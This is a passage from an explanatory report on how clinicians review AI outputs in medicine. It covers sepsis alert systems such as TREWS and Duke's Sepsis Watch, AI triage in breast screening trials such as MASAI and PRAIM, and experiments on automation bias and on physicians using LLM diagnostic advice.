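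- On a night when the department is overwhelmed, staff are slower to confirm alerts and slower at everything else.
- A doctor who is trying to resuscitate a patient won't stop to fill in a form, which would put some of the sickest patients in the slow group.
- On the other hand, very sick patients may attract attention sooner, which would make prompt confirmation look less helpful than it is.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that confirming an alert has no effect. Half of 2,000 patients have straightforward sepsis, and 12% of them die. The other half have a puzzling form, and 20% of them die. Clinicians promptly confirm 800 of the straightforward cases and 400 of the puzzling ones. Among the 1,200 patients with prompt confirmation, 176 die, or 14.7%. Among the other 800, 144 die, or 18%. The gap is 3.3 points, the same as in the study, even though confirmation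 had no effect on who died.

Adams and colleagues adjusted for patients' symptoms and for how ill they were, which should remove some of this bias. But they could adjust only for what was in the record, which may not show that a case was puzzling or that the doctor had six other patients waiting.

The study also had no group of patients without TREWS. Some doctors who confirmed an alert would have recognized sepsis just as quickly without one. So even if prompt recognition saves lives, 3.3 points isn't an estimate of what a hospital would gain by installing the system.

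### Sepsis Watch: a nurse telephones the doctor

Duke University Hospital already had pop-up alerts for sepsis, and its staff had learned to ignore them. In November 2018 the hospital introduced Sepsis Watch, which sends its model's results to someone who isn't treating the patient.

Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, describe how it works:

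1. Every hour, a model estimates how likely each patient in the emergency department is to develop sepsis in the next four hours.
2. A tablet application shows each patient as a colored card: black for patients who already meet the criteria for sepsis, then red, orange and yellow for high, medium and low risk.
3. A nurse from the hospital's rapid response team watches the cards from outside the department. For each black or red card, she reads the patient's chart and telephones the attending physician.
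4. If the physician agrees that sepsis is likely, the nurse helps to make sure that staff order and complete each treatment step.

The nurse has time set aside to look into alerts, which few emergency physicians have. According to *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, about 14 patients a day met the sepsis criteria during the six-month pilot, and another 7 were at high risk. If reviewing each patient took 15 minutes, the hospital would need more than five hours of an experienced nurse's time every day.

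### The work of making the calls

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, and Elizabeth Anne Watkins studied how Duke introduced the system. Their main finding, published in Data & Society's *Repairing Innovation*, was that the new technology disrupted relationships in the hospital and that nurses did most of the work of repairing them. This "repair work" was not part of the software's design, and they argue that hospitals tend to overlook and undervalue it.

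Much of the nurses' work was persuading doctors who were senior to them, often didn't know them and hadn't asked for their help. One nurse told Sandhu's team that some doctors suspected the calls had to do with lawsuits, and worried that they might be sued if they declined treatment and the patient then developed sepsis. The nurses learned to open with a detail from the chart, to show that they had looked into the case. They didn't press the point if the doctor disagreed, since they were working from a screen and the doctor had seen the patient.

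Nurses also took care over when to call. They avoided calling just before a shift change, asked whether it was a good moment, and saved up several patients for one call. Doctors still found the calls disruptive, especially when they learned nothing new. One said that whenever he ordered blood cultures, he could count on a call from Sepsis Watch an hour later. Duke eventually let nurses skip the call when the doctor had clearly ruled out sepsis or already started treatment.

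Nurses also had to explain a model that gives no reasons for its scores. WIRED's *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* quotes Dina Sarro, who helped lead the nurses, saying she "wouldn't have a good answer" when doctors asked why the model had flagged a patient. People made up their own explanations. One nurse wrongly believed that the system searched records for keywords, and one doctor told colleagues to trust it because it was probably smarter than they were. Duke changed its training and documentation in response to what Elish and the nurses reported.

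Some of this tact had a medical drawback because it delayed warnings to doctors. The protocol required nurses to call immediately about high-risk patients, but they sometimes waited for more test results to feel confident enough. A doctor in the middle of a resuscitation could be out of reach for an hour or two. Grouping calls spares the doctor some interruptions, but it delays the warning about the first patient in the group. Duke could measure these delays by recording when each card turned red, when the nurse called and when the patient received antibiotics.

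Despite their complaints, physicians told Sandhu's team that a phone call got their attention immediately and that they were more likely to ignore pop-ups. The study was small, with eight nurses and seven physicians, and four of the 15 participants had helped design the program.

It is unclear whether patients benefited. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation, which developed Sepsis Watch, reports that the hospital has doubled its performance on the three-hour SEP-1 steps since the launch. That is a large improvement in treatment, but the figure is the developer's own before-and-after comparison and doesn't measure survival. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) covers how Duke introduced the system rather than its effect on patients. WIRED reported in 2020 that a clinical trial had finished, but Duke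 doesn't seem to have published the system's effect on survival.

According to Royer's (2020) summary of *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins also wonder whether the improvement came simply from the calls reminding doctors about sepsis, rather than from the model. A physician in Sandhu's study described imagining the Sepsis Watch team looking down on her from upstairs while she waited for the phone to ring. If reminders explain most of the effect, nurses with an ordinary checklist might achieve nearly as much.

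### Trials and large evaluations since

In San Diego, a model called COMPOSER alerts the patient's nurse, who decides whether to tell a physician. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* explains that nurses get the alert because an emergency physician may have 15 to 20 patients at once, and because the alert appears only when somebody opens the patient's chart, which nurses do more often. Nurses relayed about 55% of the alerts to a physician. HealthDay's *AI Model for Early Prediction of Sepsis Improves Outcomes* (2024) reports that mortality fell significantly and compliance with the treatment steps rose after the launch. The study compared patients before and after the launch, so other changes at the hospital could explain part of the improvement.

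Nguyen and colleagues describe a program that combined automated monitoring, nurse navigators and remote consultations in five emergency departments. Compliance with SEP-1 rose from 68.4% to 78.3%. This was another before-and-after comparison. The hospitals introduced all three parts together, so the study can't show what the nurses contributed.

Randomized evidence is scarcer. A 2025 review, *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, found 11 studies of alerts in emergency care, but only three looked at what happened after the alert. One was a single-center randomized trial in Thailand. With the alert, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour of arriving, compared with about 60% under usual care. At three hours the gap was 5.5 percentage points. The trial provides better evidence than the TREWS comparison does that an alert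 can speed up treatment, although faster antibiotics don't guarantee that more patients survive.

Larger trials are possible. *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti, 2025) reports one that randomly assigned groups of patients to a warning system for deterioration in general, including sepsis.

### What the person contributes

A dedicated nurse may work better than a pop-up, and asking for a verdict may work better than just displaying a warning, but the systems in these cases differ in too many other ways to show either.

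| | Epic version 2 | TREWS | Sepsis Watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who handles the alert | Clinicians treating the patient | Clinicians treating the patient, who record a verdict | A dedicated nurse, who telephones the physician |
| Setting | Four health systems | Five hospitals | One emergency department |
| Alerts that were right | 13–26%, by automated criteria | 38% of those evaluated, by clinicians' own judgment | Physicians reported false alarms, but not how many |
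| Evidence about patients | The 2026 study didn't measure outcomes | Lower mortality after prompt confirmation, without random assignment | The developer's report of better compliance with treatment steps |

*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* warns against attributing the contrast between Epic and TREWS to a single cause, but suggests that involving clinicians in the design of TREWS was a major factor. That is plausible, but the effect of their involvement is hard to separate from the quality of the model, because their main request, to wait for signs of organ trouble, changed which patients the software flagged. Clinicians' help with the design may have improved the accuracy of TREWS as much as the later checking of its alerts did.

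The cleanest comparison in this section is between the two versions of Epic's model, because researchers ran both on the same patients. It shows that better software can halve false alarms without changing staffing. No comparable study has kept the software the same and changed who receives the alert. Hundreds of hospitals now use Epic's second version, so researchers could randomly assign some to alert physicians, some to alert bedside nurses and some to employ a nurse who makes calls. They would need to count unnecessary antibiotics and staff hours as well as deaths.

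Until then, a hospital can at least work out what a human filter would cost:

staff time per real case = time per alert ÷ positive predictive value

If a nurse spends 10 minutes on each alert, she needs on average 77 minutes to find one real case at Michigan, where 13% of alerts are correct, and 40 minutes at Emory, where 25% are. Finding a case takes nearly twice as long at Michigan because fewer of the alerts are correct, regardless of the nurse's skill.

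Her hours are worth paying for only if she stops some false alarms from reaching her colleagues. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse in California, told Scientific American that his hospital has a central monitoring team, but roughly half of its alerts are false and the bedside staff have to evaluate every one. In that case, the hospital is paying for a team that doesn't spare bedside nurses the work of checking alerts.

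A nurse who responds only to alerts also can't help the patients the model misses, which at Michigan means at least 16 of the 41 in the table. Sepsis Watch could in principle do better, because its screen also shows low-risk patients. But the nurse isn't in the room with them, and she is instructed to call about the black and red cards. One of Duke's emergency physicians remembered at least two patients who went to intensive care without any call from Sepsis Watch.

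## Breast screening: dividing the reading between radiologists and AI

Sepsis alerts gave busy staff more to check, whereas European breast screening programs have mostly turned to AI to reduce the amount of reading. These programs normally use double reading, in which two radiologists examine every woman's mammograms (X-ray images of the breasts). Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite an analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. A program that screens 100,000 women therefore does 100,000 extra readings to find about 44 more cancers. Many countries are also short of breast radiologists.

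If the radiologists see nothing suspicious, the woman goes back to routine screening. Otherwise they can recall her for more tests, or take a difficult case to a consensus meeting and decide together. Four outcomes matter most when comparing ways of reading:

- cancers detected, which a laboratory confirms from tissue;
- recalls, which are worrying for the woman and use up appointments;
- false positives, meaning recalls of women who turn out not to have cancer;
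- interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years if no further round is due.

Interval cancers are the best test of safety because they include the cancers that the readers missed. A program that dropped its second reader and began missing tumors might not know for months, until the women found lumps themselves. But not every interval cancer is the result of a reading mistake. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, studied 119 interval cancers from a Swiss program. Radiologists who re-examined the earlier mammograms saw signs of cancer in only 31%.

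### How the Swedish trial used a risk score

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, a program called Transpara sorted the examinations before any radiologist saw them:

1. The software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. The manufacturer had calibrated the scale to put about a tenth of examinations at each score.
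2. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9. Two radiologists read those that scored 10.
3. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 to 10, the software also marked suspicious spots, but radiologists were supposed to read the images before turning the marks on.
4. The riskiest 1% carried an extra flag. The instructions were to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false positive.

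A radiologist made the final decision in every case, so this was still a human-in-the-loop system. Lång's team deliberately showed radiologists the AI score at the start, hoping they would look harder at high-risk examinations and raise fewer false alarms about low-risk ones. Showing the score this early seems to invite automation bias, and laboratory studies have found that wrong AI scores can mislead mammogram readers.

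The hospital's image archive assigned each woman to a group automatically after staff had taken her mammograms. The women didn't know their group, but the radiologists did. They rolled a die before each session to decide which group's examinations to read. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each examination without AI.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the screening results. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) later reported the interval cancers.

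| | With AI | Double reading without AI | Ratio of rates (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women analyzed | 53,043 | 52,872 | |
| Cancers detected | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) | 1.29 (1.09 to 1.51) |
| Recalls | 1,110 | 1,027 | 1.08 (0.99 to 1.17) |
| False positives | 772 | 765 | 1.01 (0.91 to 1.11) |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 | 0.88 (0.65 to 1.18) |
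| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 | 44.2% fewer |

The number of readings fell almost entirely because the rules assigned one radiologist instead of two to more than nine in ten examinations. Lång and colleagues did not time the radiologists, but they estimate that, at 50 examinations an hour, the drop in readings for the first 80,000 women would have saved one radiologist 4.6 months of work.

### Where radiologists still mattered

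Lång's report on those first 80,000 women also shows how well the score separated them:

| Risk score | Examinations | Cancers detected | Examinations read per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

At 50 examinations an hour, a radiologist would read low-risk mammograms for about 100 hours to find one cancer. That is close to nominal review, and a radiologist would be unlikely to stay fully alert. The radiologists did have some information that the software lacked, because women could report symptoms such as a lump. Symptoms accounted for 114 of the 440 recalls among women with scores of 1 to 9.

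Radiologists made a much bigger difference at the top of the scale. They recalled 189 of the 490 women whose examinations had the extra flag, despite the instruction to recall all but obvious false positives. Of those 189 women, 136 had cancer. Automatic recall would have brought in another 301 women, in a group that had 617 false positives altogether. Most of these extra recalls would probably have been false alarms, though some of the women may have had cancers that the radiologists wrongly dismissed.

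The radiologists may also have improved with practice. AI-supported reading found 20% more cancers than double reading among the first 80,000 women and 29% more in the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists got used to the software and came to trust it as they saw the results of recalls. The increase could also be due to chance.

### What the interval cancers show

The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers in the AI group, partly because of the work it would save. The confidence interval for the ratio ends at 1.18, just inside this limit of 1.20 (the non-inferiority margin), so AI-supported reading passed.

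The study did not show that AI prevents interval cancers. ecancer reported that AI reduces later diagnoses by 12%, but the confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. For a group of this size, an 18% increase would mean about 17 more women with an interval cancer.

The rates work out at about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. So AI-supported reading found 76 more cancers at screening but was followed by only 11 fewer interval cancers. Chance could account for some of the other 65. Others may be cancers that double reading would have caught at the next round, in which case the women gained an earlier diagnosis. The rest may be overdiagnosis, meaning cancers that would never have caused trouble and were treated unnecessarily.

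The types of cancer give mixed evidence on whether the additional cancers were worth finding. The AI group had 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive kind, compared with 6 in the other group. It had no more of the lowest-grade in situ cancers, which haven't spread into surrounding tissue and often never do. But of the 53 additional invasive cancers, 33 were grade I, the least aggressive grade. The next screening round should help to settle the question, because radiologists should find fewer cancers in the AI group if the additional ones were early finds.

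Until then, the rise in sensitivity from 73.8% to 80.5% is hard to interpret. Sensitivity here is the proportion of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening, so finding a harmless cancer raises it as much as finding a dangerous one.

### A German study in which radiologists chose when to use AI

In PRAIM, a study in Germany's national screening program, two radiologists still read every woman's images. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 461,818 women at 12 sites. The software, Vara MG, labeled about 57% of examinations "normal" in the worklist. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it had a "safety net", an alert with a suggested location that appeared only if the radiologist had read the images and found nothing. She then had to accept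 or reject the suggestion. She formed her own opinion before seeing the alert, though she already knew whether the examination had been labeled normal.

In the AI group of 260,739 women, radiologists saw 2,233 safety-net alerts and accepted 1,077. This led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues say these cancers would otherwise have been missed, but that may be slightly too strong because the second radiologist might have caught some. Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts, and nobody will know how many of those rejections were right until follow-up is complete.

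Radiologists also recalled 1,905 women whose examinations the AI had labelled normal, and 20 of them had cancer. That is about 95 recalls for each cancer, compared with fewer than three when they accepted an alert.

PRAIM wasn't randomized, and the radiologists' choice of software nearly spoiled the comparison. An examination went into the AI group if at least one of its two readers submitted the report in Vara's viewer. Some radiologists used that viewer for the examinations labeled normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest, so the AI group contained more of the easy examinations. They switched because for a time Vara's viewer couldn't enlarge all four images together, and because their annotations didn't transfer well between programs for consensus meetings.

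| | Read with AI | Read without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of examinations labeled normal | 59.4% | 53.3% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 labeled normal | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 others | 15.7 | 12.5 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 overall | 6.4 | 6.0 |

Radiologists with AI found about a quarter more cancers in the examinations without a normal label, but only 8% more overall because they had fewer of those examinations. The mix of clinics distorted the Kenyan trial's crude result in a similar way.

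Eisemann's team had to change their analysis plan. They gave the most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to be in either group, given the label and the radiologists reading. The adjusted cancer detection rates were 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). This increase is consistent with the table and the number of cancers found through the safety net.

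The finding about recalls depends more on the adjustment. Before it, radiologists recalled 44.5 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.4 without. The adjusted rates were 37.4 and 38.3. Correcting for the normal label alone would have made AI look worse, so the reversal must come from accounting for which radiologists read the images. That correction is reasonable because some radiologists recall more women than others with or without AI, though random assignment would have made it unnecessary.

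More than half of the additional cancers in PRAIM were in situ, so overdiagnosis is a bigger worry than in MASAI. PRAIM hasn't yet reported interval cancers. The authors' affiliations include Vara.

### Three ways to divide the work

MASAI used AI for triage, to decide how many radiologists should read each examination. A screening program could instead replace the second radiologist with AI, or let AI clear low-risk examinations without a radiologist reading them.

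ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of 55,581 women, tested AI as a second reader. Two radiologists and the AI read every examination, and the AI could send a case to the consensus meeting by itself. The researchers then compared the cases flagged by one radiologist plus the AI with those flagged by the two radiologists. Eisemann and colleagues report that one radiologist plus the AI found 4% more cancers (0% to 9%) with 4% fewer recalls. This is better evidence than a simulation on old images, because cases the AI flagged led to real tests. But a second radiologist still read every examination, so the study can't show how the first would behave without one.

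Evidence from Britain's National Health Service (NHS) is further from practice. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* simulated replacing the second reader with Google's system on 115,973 past mammograms. In the simulation, reading time fell by 32% and detection rose by 17.7%. When the system then ran at 12 sites without affecting care, its scores had shifted enough to need new thresholds. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes GEMINI, another British study, which added AI after the human readers. Senior radiologists looked again whenever only the AI recommended a recall, which adds a safety check but doesn't save any reading.

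The main new evidence on AI reading alone is a Spanish study published in Nature Medicine in March 2026. Under its AI strategy, no radiologist read the low-risk examinations. Radiologists' workload was 63.6% lower and detection was 15.2% higher (6.6% to 24.4%), but recalls also rose by 14.8% (9.0% to 20.6%), an increase that failed the study's non-inferiority test (cancer.fr, 2026).

Simulation had suggested that recalls would fall. When Eisemann and colleagues recalculated PRAIM's results as if nobody had read the examinations labeled normal, recalls fell by 15% and detection stayed 16.7% above the comparison group's. The conflict may be due to differences in country and software, or to the simulation's assumption that the radiologists' other decisions would stay the same. In practice, a radiologist who knows that the software has removed the easy cases may become more suspicious of those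 that remain.

| Use of AI | Who reads | Best evidence | Reading saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | One radiologist for most women, two for the riskiest | Randomized trial with interval cancers (MASAI) | 44% of readings |
| Second reader | One radiologist and the AI | Comparison on the same women, with both radiologists still reading (ScreenTrustCAD); NHS simulation | 32% of reading time, in the simulation |
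| AI alone for low-risk examinations | Nobody, unless the AI finds some risk | Prospective Spanish study; PRAIM simulation | 64% of workload in Spain, 57% in the simulation |

Only triage has passed a randomized test on interval cancers, in one country and with one product. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* says that Denmark's program also reports better detection and a third less reading since it introduced AI, but that compares different periods. To use AI alone, a program would particularly need to know how many interval cancers occur among the women whose mammograms nobody read. MASAI's six cancers in 30,464 low-risk examinations are encouraging, but that count includes only cancers that a radiologist noticed.

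### Why other clinics can't simply copy this

In breast screening, radiologists use a standard set of images to answer one narrow question: whether to recall the woman. A single score can therefore sort the cases, with a cutoff that researchers fix in advance or an algorithm learns. A visit to a Penda clinic, by contrast, involves several decisions, any of which could be wrong. An LLM might rate the visit as low risk because the clinician forgot to record the worrying symptom. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, makes a similar distinction and finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, where software points things out in images.

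MASAI also had data on who had cancer. Tissue samples settled most questions about whether the women whom radiologists recalled had cancer, and Sweden's cancer registry recorded later diagnoses among the others. It is often less clear whether a patient had sepsis, and successful treatment can hide the answer. Most clinics also have no registry of the diagnoses they missed.

Having two radiologists read each examination made it much safer to experiment with AI. When MASAI removed one radiologist from a low-risk examination, another still read it. A family doctor usually works alone, so letting AI handle her low-risk patients would leave no doctor reviewing them. This arrangement resembles the Spanish study much more than MASAI, so the evidence for it is weaker.

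Organized follow-up limited the harm from a missed cancer and let researchers measure that harm. Swedish women return for screening every 18 months to two years, and only 0.2% of those who attended opted out of the trial. In Tanzania's eye screening, where follow-up was much poorer, researchers would struggle to learn what happened to people with a negative result.

Even another breast screening program should be careful about applying these results. Fourteen of the 16 radiologists in MASAI had more than five years' experience, and the trial didn't let anyone with less than two years' experience read alone. Software also changes. Vara updated its AI models three times during PRAIM. Lång's team plans to keep the MASAI mammograms so that researchers can run newer versions on them. This will show which cancers a new version would flag, but not whether a radiologist would agree to recall the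 woman.

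## Do clinicians and patients correct a wrong AI answer?

Nobody will know for years how many alerts the radiologists in the German screening study were wrong to reject. Experiments can give an answer much sooner because they use cases with known answers. Researchers show clinicians advice that is sometimes wrong and count how often they correct it.

Two rates describe how well a person reviews AI outputs. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that she corrects, and the wrongful override rate is the share of correct outputs that she changes for the worse. A clinician who accepts everything scores zero on both. One who ignores the AI will avoid many of its errors, but she also loses its help in cases she would have got wrong alone. Most experiments measure only one of these problems, so a reader may conclude from studies of automation bias that doctors trust AI too much, or from studies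 of unused advice that they trust it too little.

### Planted errors

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. According to *Augmentation or erosion*, the researchers had simulated the product. They made the first 10 suggestions correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

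In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) in 20 brain scans, reading each scan with and without AI. In some scans, the AI had marked a harmless variation in the blood vessels as an aneurysm.

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants nine written cases of acute respiratory failure. The participants judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Some of the AI predictions they saw came from models the researchers had deliberately biased. The Hospitalist reports that 226 participants also saw explanations of the predictions, while 231 did not.

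In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested advice from GPT-4o, the 2024 model that Penda chose for AI Consult. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on what LLMs can do and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult the LLM's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors in three of the six recommendations.

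| Task and readers | Compared with | Accuracy in the comparison | Accuracy with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, inexperienced | Right advice | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Mammograms, moderately experienced | Right advice | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Mammograms, very experienced | Right advice | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Brain scans, inexperienced | No AI | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Brain scans, moderately experienced | No AI | 60.0% | 46.7% |
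| Brain scans, very experienced | No AI | 63.3% | 63.3% |
| Respiratory failure, mixed hospital staff | No AI | 73.0% | 61.7% |
| Written cases, AI-trained physicians | Right advice in all six cases | 84.9% | 73.3%, with wrong advice in three of the six |

Wrong advice makes people less accurate, but the size of the effect depends on the comparison. Dratsch and Qazi compared wrong advice with right advice, so their gaps combine the harm from wrong advice with the lost benefit of right advice. The other two experiments compared wrong advice with no AI, which is closer to what a hospital wants to know before buying an AI system. They also found harm, except among the most experienced readers of brain scans. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites another simulation, with 223 health professionals, in which wrong advice also made people less accurate than they were unaided.

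The last row of the table understates the effect of each error, because half of the cases in that group had sound advice. The gap between the groups was 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the planted errors did not affect scores on the sound cases, scores on the flawed cases must have been about 28 points lower. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of physicians consulted the LLM, so the drop among those who read the bad advice was probably larger.

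Experimental conditions could bias these results in either direction. Real products don't usually make serious errors in 30% or 50% of cases, and someone who notices several mistakes in an hour may become suspicious and check more carefully than she would at work. But a research volunteer has no patient who could die and may give a newly announced product the benefit of the doubt, which could make her less careful. A catch rate from one of these studies is a poor predictor of the rate in a particular clinic, but it does show that we can't assume a qualified reviewer will catch nearly everything.

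One recent trial was more encouraging. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists assessed patients with help from AMIE, a medical LLM system from Google. They reported clinically significant hallucinations (statements that the model had made up) in 6.5% of its responses, such as a feature of a heart scan that the scan report didn't mention. Cardiologists overseeing AMIE caught most of its hallucinations, and the assessments contained fewer errors overall. However, the 6.5% excludes any hallucinations that the cardiologists failed to notice. An invented scan finding is also easier to catch than a plausible but wrong choice between two diagnoses, because the doctor can check the scan report.

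### Experience protects, up to a point

In both imaging studies, the most experienced readers were least swayed by wrong AI advice. In the aneurysm study they weren't swayed at all, but that result is based on only 30 readings. In the mammogram study, even the very experienced group was right less than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

Experienced doctors also have less to gain. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that lists of possible diagnoses from an LLM made less experienced physicians more accurate, but not specialists. Biased lists removed much of the benefit. This leaves hospitals with an awkward choice, because the junior doctors whom the tool helps most when it's right are also the least able to tell when it's wrong.

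Automation bias can also change clinicians' confidence without changing their answers. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents rated mammograms, then saw the AI's output and gave a reason for any change. They sometimes changed a rating because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own judgment. Counting only changed answers would miss this effect, even though a more confident doctor may order fewer tests.

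### Good advice that goes unused

Physicians may also fail to use correct AI answers. In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024) randomly assigned 50 American physicians to diagnose up to six written cases in an hour, with or without GPT-4. Both groups could use their normal references. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the same cases themselves, its median score was 92%.

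GPT-4 is long out of date, and so is its 92% score, but it is still unclear why the doctors gained so little from using it. They may have seen better answers and rejected them, or they may never have got better answers. The researchers had refined their prompt over several rounds, while the physicians wrote their own, and five of the 25 physicians in the GPT-4 group had never used it before. Doctors who ask narrow questions get narrow answers, and we can't tell from the trial's main results whether these doctors asked poor questions or rejected good answers.

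A study of chest X-rays avoids this ambiguity, because radiologists were shown the AI's estimate of the probability of each disease without having to ask for it (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*). On average, the estimates didn't make them more accurate. The researchers compared the radiologists' answers with what they should have concluded from the same information, and found that they gave the AI's estimate too little weight relative to their own opinion. The radiologists also treated the estimate as independent evidence, although both were based on the same image.

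The second mistake, counting the same evidence twice, is easy to make. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease, and then a shadow on the X-ray makes the radiologist put the odds at 3 to 1 in favor. The AI also gives odds of 3 to 1. If the two judgments were based on separate evidence, the combined odds would be 9 to 1, or a 90% chance. But if both are based on the same shadow, the odds are still 3 to 1, or 75%. A radiologist who makes this mistake becomes too confident when the AI agrees with her and gives it too little weight when it disagrees.

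Agarwal's team concluded that unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone. The Swedish screening trial divided the work less sharply, since a radiologist still read every mammogram.

The pattern also appears outside radiology. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from medicine and other fields. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The combination tended to beat both when the people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

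A hospital could therefore truthfully say that a tool has improved its doctors' diagnoses, even if those diagnoses are still worse than the tool would give by itself. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) summarizes a recent JAMA article that raises the possibility that physician supervision sometimes lowers accuracy.

Studies since Goh's trial have found more favorable results for doctors assisted by AI compared with unassisted doctors. NEJM Clinician describes a later trial in which 92 physicians made treatment and testing decisions in five complex cases, and those with GPT-4 did significantly better than those without it. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) add in *AI Consilium* that the physicians with GPT-4 took longer and didn't clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. Bokov's team also cites meta-analyses from 2026 in which clinicians with LLMs outperformed those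 without them on several measures of diagnosis, though the results varied widely and studies with disappointing results may have gone unpublished.

### Is the AI really better by itself?

One reason to doubt the size of the AI's lead in these studies is the scoring. Goh's trial used a 19-point scale, with only 4 points for the final diagnosis and the next steps. The other 15 were for listing three plausible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each. A doctor who is sure of the diagnosis may not write out the evidence against her third choice, but an LLM will complete every part of the answer. On the final diagnosis alone, the odds of a correct answer were 1.4 times as high with GPT-4 as without it, but the confidence interval ran from 0.7 to 2.8, so the trial provides little evidence on whether GPT-4 helped doctors with the final diagnosis, the part that matters most to the patient.

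A much larger study, *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), has a similar weakness. Each of its 250 physicians wrote some treatment plans for difficult cases unaided, some with a searchable reference and some with an AI tool called MedGPT Clinical Explorer. The average scores were 53, 61 and 66 out of 100. The reference, which drew on the same knowledge base as the tool, therefore provided more than half of the tool's benefit. The tool's own plans scored 19 points higher than the average plan by physicians using it.

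The score measures how fully a plan covers requirements that a panel of senior physicians wrote without first seeing the tool's plans. This makes the test fairer, but a sensible plan that the panel hadn't thought of would earn little credit. Several authors work for a medical technology company. The study shows that the tool writes more complete plans than busy doctors do, but nobody has yet tested whether patients live longer with its help.

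Written cases also leave out part of the clinician's job, because somebody has already talked to the patient, examined her and decided which details to record. A written version of the Nevada sepsis case would either mention the patient's dialysis catheter, which nearly gives away the answer, or leave it out, which would make the nurse's refusal to give fluids look like a mistake. The radiologists in Agarwal's study became more accurate when they could see the patient's clinical history, which the AI didn't have.

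These objections are serious arguments against removing the doctor, but they give less support for relying on the doctor as a safety check. In the planted-error experiments, participants followed the wrong advice even though they had the correct information in front of them. Live conversation may not solve the problem, either. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, in which an AI listened to physicians interviewing simulated patients and made suggestions, also found signs of over-reliance.

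### Who should answer first?

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues, some of whom had worked on Goh's trial, tested whether a better procedure would help. They reused that trial's cases and scoring but gave physicians a customized version of GPT-4. Participants pasted in the whole case, so they didn't need to know how to write a good prompt. For 27 physicians, the AI gave its opinion first. Another 43 wrote down their own answers first and pasted them in with the case. The AI was supposed to set out where its answers and the physician's agreed and disagreed, and to criticize both.

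| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with ordinary references | 75% |
| Physician first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then physician | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

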